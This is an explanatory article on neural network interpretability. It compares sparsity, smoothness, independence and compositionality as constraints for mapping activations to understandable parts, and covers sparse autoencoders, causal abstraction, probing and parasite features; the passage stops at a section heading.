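# Sparsity, smoothness, independence and compositionality as constraints in neural network interpretability

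## What is being mapped, and what the four constraints say

Neural network interpretability is the study of how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Engineers design the network and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input. But people can't understand the recorded numbers just by reading them.

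Much of the field looks for a mapping, a function that turns the network's internal numbers into parts a person can understand, such as "legal language" or "a patch of grass". Many mappings fit the same numbers, so every method adds an assumption about what the parts are like. The four main assumptions are that few parts are active at once (sparsity), parts change gradually (smoothness), parts vary independently (independence), and parts combine into wholes by fixed rules (compositionality). It is an open question whether any of these assumptions leads to the parts the network uses.

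### Activations and neurons

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer produces an activation, a list of $d$ numbers written as a vector $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, for each input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the main activation at each token is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each token separately.

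The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate at a time. This makes some sense inside an MLP, where a simple function acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives the coordinates a special status, and researchers call them neurons. The residual stream has no such special coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why with a thought experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If we multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and build its inverse into the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the network behaves exactly as before.

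Even in an MLP, single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the vision network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several things that seem unrelated are called polysemantic.

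### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

A leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons. "Feature" has no settled definition, but Elhage and colleagues' working definition is a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. The overlap causes interference, since a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. If each feature is rarely present, few features are active together and there is little interference.

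Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

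Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and still found polysemantic neurons. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each is followed by its own next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only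 $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron that responds to both features.

Superposition presupposes that features are directions at all. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which treats an activation as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $z_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the activation more simply, as the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. Only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear, so the concepts may be very complicated functions of the input. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum came close to the activation for a picture containing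 both. Adding the two pictures pixel by pixel would only give a blur.

"Linear" covers several claims, and one can hold without the others. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three: a simple linear classifier, or probe, can read the concept from the activation; adding a direction to the activation changes the output accordingly; and the activation as a whole is a mixture of such directions. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that all features are represented linearly, and the weak version says that only some are. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. (A curved set of activations like this is a concept manifold.) They object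 that no finding could refute the weak version, because its defender can always reply that the failed case was not among the "some". They propose tying each claim to one network, one layer, one feature and one dataset.

Changing only the feature can change the result. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

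### Where the constraint goes

A mapping takes an activation $x$ and returns $m$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_m$, called latents, each meant to correspond to one understandable part. Most mappings also include a way to reconstruct the activation from the latents, so researchers can measure how much was lost.

Researchers can constrain the mapping after training, with the network frozen. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but the mapping may show structure that the network lacks. Alternatively, they can constrain the network during training, for instance by forcing most of its weights to zero, so that its own units become readable. These units are real parts of the computation, but the resulting network is a different one and often weaker. A local constraint also does not always hold. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to make the neurons of a layer compete so that each would specialise.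 More neurons became interpretable, but the suppressed ones kept a faint mixture of features, which a later normalisation step could amplify again.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most widely used mapping of the after-training kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It consists of an encoder, which computes the latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

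Each row of the matrix $W$ is a pattern to look for, and a latent is active only if the match is strong enough to exceed the threshold set by $c$. The columns of $D$ are the directions $d_j$, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

averaged over a large set of activations. The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Counting the active latents would be a more direct charge, but a count does not change when a latent changes slightly, so it gives training no slope to follow. The columns of $D$ must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every latent and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without switching anything off.

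Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. Because there are eight times as many latents as neurons, the equation $x = Dz + b$ has infinitely many solutions for $z$, and training favors those with few active latents. Some newer variants enforce sparsity differently. A top-$k$ SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest latents instead of using a sparsity penalty.

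### A penalty is an assumption about the data

An inductive bias is an assumption that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, compare it to "training data in disguise" because it supplies information that the observations do not. Probability theory makes the comparison exact for the SAE's penalty.

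Suppose that activations arise as $x = Dz$ plus random Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ (the offset $b$ is left out for simplicity). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the latents given the activation is proportional to $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, where the prior $p(z)$ is the probability of the latents before anyone has seen the activation. The most probable latents are those that minimise the negative logarithm of this product:

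$$-\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(z) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log p(z) + \text{constant}$$

Suppose that each latent follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponentially decaying tails, so that $p(z_j) \propto e^{-\nu |z_j|}$. Then $-\log p(z)$ is $\nu \sum_j |z_j|$ plus a constant. Multiplying everything by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE's loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\nu$. An SAE's latents are never negative, so only the right half of the distribution applies. Changing the penalty changes the assumed prior. For instance, penalising the squares of the latents amounts to assuming a Gaussian distribution, as the statistical survey *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) explains.

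The derivation shows that the prior treats every latent as independent of every other, because the penalty is a sum and the exponential of a sum is a product. The loss is also a sum over tokens, so it treats each token as independent of its neighbours. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the common SAE variants all make this assumption about tokens, although in real text the preceding tokens predict much of the next activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) makes the same point about images, since shuffling a picture's patches after the network has processed them leaves the SAE's loss unchanged.

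The prior should not be read too literally. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) warns that an incorrect prior does not necessarily lead to a wrong solution, and that the most probable solution need not look like a sample from the prior. For example, a random draw from a Laplace prior is practically never exactly zero, yet minimising the L1 penalty produces many exact zeros. An SAE also uses one fixed encoder to estimate the latents of each activation in a single step, rather than searching for the most probable ones. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such a simple encoder cannot always find the best sparse solution.

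### Identifiability

Suppose that some true dictionary $D^*$ and true latents $z^*$ did generate the activations. Could anyone recover them? For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$D^* z^* = (D^* A)(A^{-1} z^*)$$

so a different dictionary with different latents fits equally well. A problem is identifiable if the data and the constraint together leave only harmless choices of $A$. Changing the order of the latents is harmless, since nothing depends on whether "cat" is number 7 or number 12. So is changing the scale of a latent or flipping its sign, provided its direction changes to match. (In an SAE, directions of fixed length settle the scale and non-negative latents settle the sign, so only the order remains free.)

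Mixing latents can make them harder to interpret without changing the reconstruction. For example, if we replace "cat" and "car" with $(\text{cat} + \text{car})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{cat} - \text{car})/\sqrt{2}$ and adjust the directions to match, the reconstruction is the same, but neither latent has a simple meaning. Sparsity can rule out the mixed description because it needs two active latents when only a cat is present, while the original needs one. Requiring only that latents be uncorrelated does not help. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, raises this problem for principal component analysis, a classical method that finds uncorrelated directions of high variance. The method's solutions are unique only up to rotation, and it is hard to attach a meaning to a latent that an equally valid one could replace.

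Researchers studying real networks cannot check recovery directly, because nobody knows the ground-truth features. They can run a weaker test, which is whether repeated training runs agree. Two runs that both recover the true features must agree, so if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same when only the random starting point changes. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because runs can agree on a wrong answer. For example, if two true directions are 60 degrees apart and a method returns only perpendicular pairs, with a fixed rule for choosing among them, every run will return the same pair, and at least one direction in it will be wrong.

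Only synthetic data, where the experimenter has chosen the true features, allows a direct comparison with them. For real networks, Klindt and colleagues propose using human interpretability as a stand-in, assuming that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them. This extra assumption is plausible for features such as cats and cars, but activation data cannot confirm it.

### The four constraints

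**Sparsity** is the assumption that only a few of the available parts are active at any one time:

$$\|z\|_0 \le k, \qquad k \ll m$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of latents that are not zero. A supermarket stocks thousands of ingredients, but a dish uses perhaps ten.

**Smoothness** is the assumption that parts change little between neighbouring points:

$$\sum_{s,t} w_{st}\, \|z_s - z_t\|^2 \ \text{ is small}$$

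where $w_{st}$ is large if $s$ and $t$ are close together. The neighbours may be consecutive tokens, adjacent patches of an image or nearby values of a quantity. Outdoor temperature behaves this way from one minute to the next. Like the L1 penalty, this sum is the negative logarithm of a prior, here a Gaussian one on the differences between neighbours. On its own it cannot distinguish "cat" and "car" from the mixtures above, because a rotation leaves these squared distances unchanged.

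**Independence** is the assumption that knowing one part tells nothing about the others:

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_m) = \prod_j p(z_j)$$

Ridgeway illustrates independence with pictures of coloured shapes. If four shapes and four colours are equally common and combine freely, each shape has probability one quarter, each colour one quarter, and each pairing one sixteenth, the product of the two. If one pairing is missing from the collection, the equation fails. It also fails for facial hair and gender, which are separate concepts but far from independent.

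**Compositionality** is the assumption that one rule, the same for all parts, produces the representation of a whole from the representations of its parts:

$$\Psi(a \text{ combined with } b) = R\big(\Psi(a), \Psi(b)\big)$$

where $\Psi$ gives the representation of a thing and $R$ is the rule. Someone who knows the words "pink" and "elephant" understands "pink elephant" without ever having met the phrase. The simplest rule is addition, which leads back to the linear representation hypothesis. Addition has a known defect, which Klindt and colleagues illustrate with "a blue triangle and a red square". The sum of the four words' vectors is the same as for "a blue square and a red triangle", so a richer rule has to record which colour belongs to which shape.

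The constraints can be combined. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty uses sparsity, independence and an additive rule of composition, but leaves out smoothness. The constraints can also conflict. For example, a latent that switches on for one token and off at the next may be sparse, but it is not smooth.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Papers call a mapping interpretable in three different senses, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

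In the narrowest sense, a mapping succeeds if it satisfies its constraint while still fitting the activations. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), that means having few active latents and a high explained variance, which is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. These numbers are easy to compute, but they can be good even if no one understands any of the latents.

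A more demanding sense is that the latents match human concepts. Anthropic tested this for the 2023 dictionary in two ways. A human evaluator scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. A language model also wrote a short description of each unit, and researchers scored the description by how well another model could use it to predict the unit's activity. The latents scored higher than the neurons on both tests. But a match with human concepts does not establish that the network uses them. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, where a probe can read the concept from the activation, from its *use*, where later layers depend on it. A network may also use features that match no existing human concept. Elhage and colleagues suggest, for example, that a network for predicting protein structure might rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has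 yet named.

For safety, the mapping most needs to let people predict and control what the network does. To test whether it does, researchers must intervene by changing a latent and watching the output. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that removing the latent removes the corresponding concept from the network's responses, that activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and that the effect stays confined to that concept. They also report that better sparsity and reconstruction scores do not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

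## Why an unconstrained mapping is uninformative

An intervention on a latent is only as informative as the mapping that defines the latent. This is true even though interventions may seem the safest of these tests, since they show what later layers do with a part of the network and not just what an observer can read from it. People who favour sparsity, smoothness, independence or compositionality disagree about which constraint is right, but they agree that a mapping's fit is evidence about the network only if the mapping could have failed to fit.

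Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a strong version of this premise for interventions. If the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task passes the test for any algorithm that solves it. (Work on statistical independence has an impossibility theorem of its own, about recovering independent factors from data alone.)

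### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network implements an algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets it out in general form. An algorithm here is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. Take the hierarchical equality task, a version of which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. It presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm is

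$$B_1 = \mathrm{same}(a_1, a_2), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{same}(a_3, a_4), \qquad \text{answer} = \mathrm{same}(B_1, B_2)$$

A network could answer correctly without computing $B_1$ or $B_2$ anywhere, so correct answers do not show that it uses this algorithm.

An interchange intervention looks inside. Suppose the base input is circle, circle, star, moon. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". The source input is square, triangle, heart, heart, for which $B_1$ is false. If we copy the source's $B_1$ into the algorithm's run on the base input, both variables are false and the answer becomes "yes". We then do the same in the network: we copy whatever part of the activation is supposed to hold $B_1$ from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers continue. If the network now answers "yes", it agrees with the algorithm on this swap. Interchange-intervention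 accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer}}{\text{swaps tried}}$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network with two true-or-false inputs. The algorithm has two internal variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree after six of them, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network answers all four ordinary inputs correctly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which swaps to try.

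Since a variable rarely sits in one neuron, researchers usually swap latents instead. An invertible mapping $\varphi$ turns the activation $x$ into latents $z = \varphi(x)$, one latent (or a group of them) stands for $B_1$, and the swap produces the activation

$$x' = \varphi^{-1}\big(z_1^{\text{source}},\, z_2^{\text{base}}, \dots, z_d^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The standard way to find $\varphi$ is distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It trains $\varphi$ by gradient descent so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The original version allowed $\varphi$ only to rotate the activations. This was enough for a network trained on hierarchical equality. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no grouping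 of single neurons matched the algorithm above, but a rotation revealed it.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesis and adjusts the mapping until the hypothesis fits as well as possible. Because the mapping is restricted to a rotation, a wrong hypothesis can still fail to fit.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when $\varphi$ can be any invertible function. They make five assumptions:

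- The possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as all strings of text do.
- Every layer is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activation. No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer is surjective onto the answers. For each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the remaining layers give it, without a tie.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one latent to spare in each layer.
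- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has some $\varphi$ that gives an IIA of 100%, as long as the swapped-in values come from real inputs. The authors support the injectivity assumption by proving that transformers with random weights are almost surely injective, if we ignore rounding. The surjectivity assumption is less secure because a language model's last layer can prevent it from ever predicting some tokens, though this seems rare in practice.

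The proof builds $\varphi$ as a lookup table. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activations can occur at a layer when nobody intervenes. There are uncountably many real numbers, so $\varphi$ can assign values to the latents so that each latent on its own identifies the input. This requires injectivity, because if two inputs shared an activation, no function of the activation could tell them apart. Anyone who reads the latent for $B_1$ can then look up the input and compute $B_1$ from it, whether or not the network ever did.

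Suppose the base is input 17 and the source is input 42. After the swap, the latent for $B_1$ points to input 42 and the rest point to input 17. No ordinary input gives this combination, so we are free to choose which activation $\varphi^{-1}$ returns for it. The combination determines the algorithm's answer, because it specifies that $B_1$ comes from input 42 and $B_2$ from input 17. If the answer should be "yes", then by surjectivity there is an activation from which the remaining layers produce "yes". There are uncountably many such activations, so we can assign a different one to each combination and keep $\varphi$ invertible. The same construction then works layer by layer.

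So $\varphi$ carries out the algorithm, and the network contributes only activations that distinguish the inputs and some way of producing each answer. The network must still answer correctly when no activations are swapped, so the theorem does not make every network equivalent to every program. But a perfect IIA is no longer evidence of *how* the network arrives at its answers.

### Finding such mappings in practice

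A mapping that exists in theory would matter less if training could never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of mapping: the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are; linear mappings like those in the original work; and reversible neural networks, which are nonlinear but have an exact inverse.

They first repeated the hierarchical equality experiment on a small three-layer network. With linear mappings, the IIA for the algorithm above dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network computes the two comparisons early and has merged them by that layer. With nonlinear mappings, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion about where the network keeps a variable thus depended on the constraint on the mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between a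 network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily determine where in the network each variable is.

The most complex mapping also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. However, one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% under every mapping. The authors attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible networks, since the first object seemed to be recoverable from the activations. So training cannot always find the mapping that the theorem guarantees.

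The other task was indirect object identification. In each sentence, two people are introduced, say Juana and Kristi, and later Kristi gives something to someone. The language model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The authors tested open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learn the task. Yet with a nonlinear mapping, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. Strangely, it was lower for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their activations had collapsed towards a few directions and become harder to tell apart.

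Random models can pass because a swap usually creates an activation that no ordinary input produces, and the mapping can place that activation wherever the later layers give the desired answer. This result undermines any claim that rests on IIA alone. Researchers have since run a similar control on SAEs.

However, training seems mainly to make a simple mapping sufficient, rather than to make a mapping possible. The largest model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA before and after that point, but networks with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. Linear mappings came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's accuracy.

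Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they drop the restriction, they have no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

### An older dispute about probes

The same argument had already played out over probes, which need not be linear. A probe for, say, a word's part of speech may score well because the activations present the property in a usable form, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task: give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. As the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is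 then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is a reason to prefer them.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers who want to measure how much information the activations hold about a property should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. But no layer can add information about the sentence, and an injective network loses none, so every layer of such a network holds exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text does. Pimentel and colleagues conceded that, in a sense, probing for linguistic properties may not be "a well grounded enterprise at all".

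Both sides had a point, because they were answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues count anything that some decoder could extract as information, while people who study networks usually want to know what later layers can use. Selectivity is an imperfect measure of that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other results suggested the opposite. Activations can help a probe predict random labels if they record which word is present, and selectivity assumes that they cannot. Randomising the activations instead of the labels does not fix this, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found the two kinds of control equivalent.

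Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes. These tasks work best when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

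The theorem shows that the dispute over probes also applies to interchange interventions, which seemed to avoid it because the network's own layers produce the answer instead of a classifier. Just as a probe can learn the task while reading an activation, $\varphi$ can learn it while reading one activation and writing another.

### Keeping the mapping linear

The most common response is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues find this plausible because later layers can probably easily use information that a linear readout can recover. Restricting mappings to linear ones also prevented the easy successes with random language models.

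Some networks encode variables nonlinearly, which is a difficulty for methods that look only for linear ones. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its length for the position. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but such methods are unlikely to find one.

The other difficulty is that linear mappings can also find variables that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a thought experiment. Suppose that a unit direction $g$ records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine ($-1$) or feminine ($+1$), and that a perpendicular direction $n$ controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English the verb does not depend on gender. Now define a latent as the coordinate along $u = (g + n)/\sqrt{2}$,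 and swap its value from a feminine sentence into a masculine one that is otherwise the same. The two activations differ by $2g$, so the swap changes the base activation by

$$\langle u,\, 2g \rangle\, u = \sqrt{2}\, u = g + n$$

Part of the gender difference has turned into a change in number. If the step along $n$ is long enough, the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", as though gender controlled the verb. A general linear mapping can also make the step as long as needed. The paper proves that such parasite features exist whenever inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction steers the output. A similar result holds for rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

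The paper then reports parasite features in real models, found using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this method found the gender-to-verb latent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the target was the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the absent carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and intervening on the learned latent had this kind of effect. Although the two-dimensional plane can control the answer, the model adds almost as well without it. Deleting the whole plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%.

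The carry case is more worrying than the gender case, because a published benchmark had suggested the carry variable as a plausible part of the computation, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. The deletion test is good evidence but not decisive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Llama may also represent the carry somewhere else, in nonlinear form. The paper suggests that SAEs could have a related problem if one latent merges a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

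### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Instead of choosing one class of mappings, researchers can report how accuracy rises as the mapping becomes more complex. This is useful because, in the Pythia results, trained and random models look alike when the mapping is complex but differ when it is simple. In the debate over probes, some researchers similarly plotted accuracy against complexity. Others combined accuracy and complexity in a single measure, description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help.

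A curve still does not determine how complex a mapping to allow. Complexity can be measured in several ways, including by the number of layers in the mapping, their width and the number of latents swapped, and these measures may rank two mappings differently. Sutter and colleagues find the linear mapping's close match with the model's accuracy suggestive, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Even linear mappings sometimes reached an IIA above the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

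### Testing on unseen data

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem directly. They accept it, and compare it with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1988 against loose definitions of computation: if any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, claims about what a system computes become trivial. They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes

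$$D_1 = \mathrm{same}(a_1, a_2), \qquad D_2 = \text{the final answer, directly from all four inputs}$$

and then outputs $D_2$. No part of this circuit checks whether the second pair matches. But $\mathrm{same}(D_1, D_2)$ always equals $B_2$, so an invertible relabelling turns the circuit into the obvious algorithm. To "set $B_1$" in it, we would have to fix $D_1$ and rewire $D_2$ at the same time.

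Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the relabelling gives full control over the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such mapping is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child who succeeds with shapes and faces really uses the general algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located by linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

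This standard catches some lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. But their other mappings, including those for random networks, passed on held-out examples because these resembled the training examples. The parasite features also worked on held-out sentences and sums. The result therefore depends on how much the new data differ from the training data, and researchers have not agreed on how different they should be. A mapping may fail because it memorised its training examples or because the network treats the new inputs differently. Unseen data can eliminate a bad mapping, but researchers still need a reason to try one mapping before another, which a constraint such as sparsity is meant to provide.

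## The case for sparse activity

The argument for trying sparse mappings first is that the world has a great many possible parts, but only a few are present at any one time. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline, "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should record tennis, the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. It does not need to record anything about cats, algebra or the thousands of other subjects that headlines can have.

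A network can store more subjects in superposition than it has dimensions, because few subjects come up together. On this view, a mapping with many latents, only a few of them active at once, should reverse the compression.

### How sparse features share a dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Let the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ be zero or positive, and let them point in opposite directions:

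$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad \hat f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

Both readings are exact unless both features are active at once, which happens on 0.01% of inputs if each feature is independently active on 1%. As the features become rarer, the readings recover almost all of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear readout never recovers more than half. The features can therefore share the dimension only if the readout is nonlinear.

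The same holds for larger layers. Shi and colleagues report that when $k$ features are active at once, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as the square of $k$ for a single linear map to read every combination. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a width that grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

These results show what a network could do, but the evidence that language models do it is less direct. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia models, in which single neurons in early layers responded to a compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. The summed activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other sequences. We would expect this pattern from superposition, but the experiment did not show that the layer held more features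 than neurons.

### Edges and word meanings

The idea predates language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes. They cut the photographs into small square patches and looked for a dictionary of patterns that could rebuild each patch as a weighted sum. To find it, they minimized the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active weights. Their method, called sparse coding, first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best weights for each patch. It then holds the weights fixed, adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and repeats both steps.

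The learned patterns looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. They resembled the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Researchers had already found those patterns by recording from animals' brains, which made the result persuasive. Principal component analysis gives patterns that spread across the whole patch. Edges emerge here, even though the objective contains nothing about them, because a small patch of a natural scene usually contains few edges, so a dictionary of edges can describe it with few active weights.

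Later researchers applied similar methods to word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Klindt and colleagues review several such studies that used a word intrusion test, in which people see several words that score highly on one latent and one that does not, and try to spot the odd one out. In a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, people were right 46% of the time with a standard, non-sparse method and 92% of the time with sparse, non-negative latents. Sparsity made the latents easier to understand, but the two methods predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

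### Why the penalty finds the right axes

A two-dimensional example shows how a sparsity penalty can favor one dictionary over another that fits equally well. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and only one is active at a time, with strength 1. Every activation is then $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. If the dictionary contains the true directions, the latents are also $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, so their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 1.

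Now rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees. The activation $(1,0)$ gets the latents $(0.707, -0.707)$, whose L1 norm is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. The reconstruction is still perfect, so only the penalty can tell the two dictionaries apart, and it favours the true one. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$ up to 90 degrees, the norm is

$$\cos\theta + \sin\theta$$

This equals 1 only at 0 degrees and at 90 degrees, where the axes have just swapped. A penalty on the squares of the latents would not favor any angle, because $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle.

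The example depends on the features being sparse. Suppose both features are active, each with strength 1, in a fraction $q$ of cases. These activations are at $(1,1)$, where the true dictionary has an L1 norm of 2 and the rotated one has a norm of only $\sqrt{2}$. The average norm is $1 + q$ for the true dictionary and $\sqrt{2}$ for the rotated one, so the penalty favours the true dictionary only if $q$ is below about 41%, and favours the rotated one above that.

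### When sparse features are recoverable

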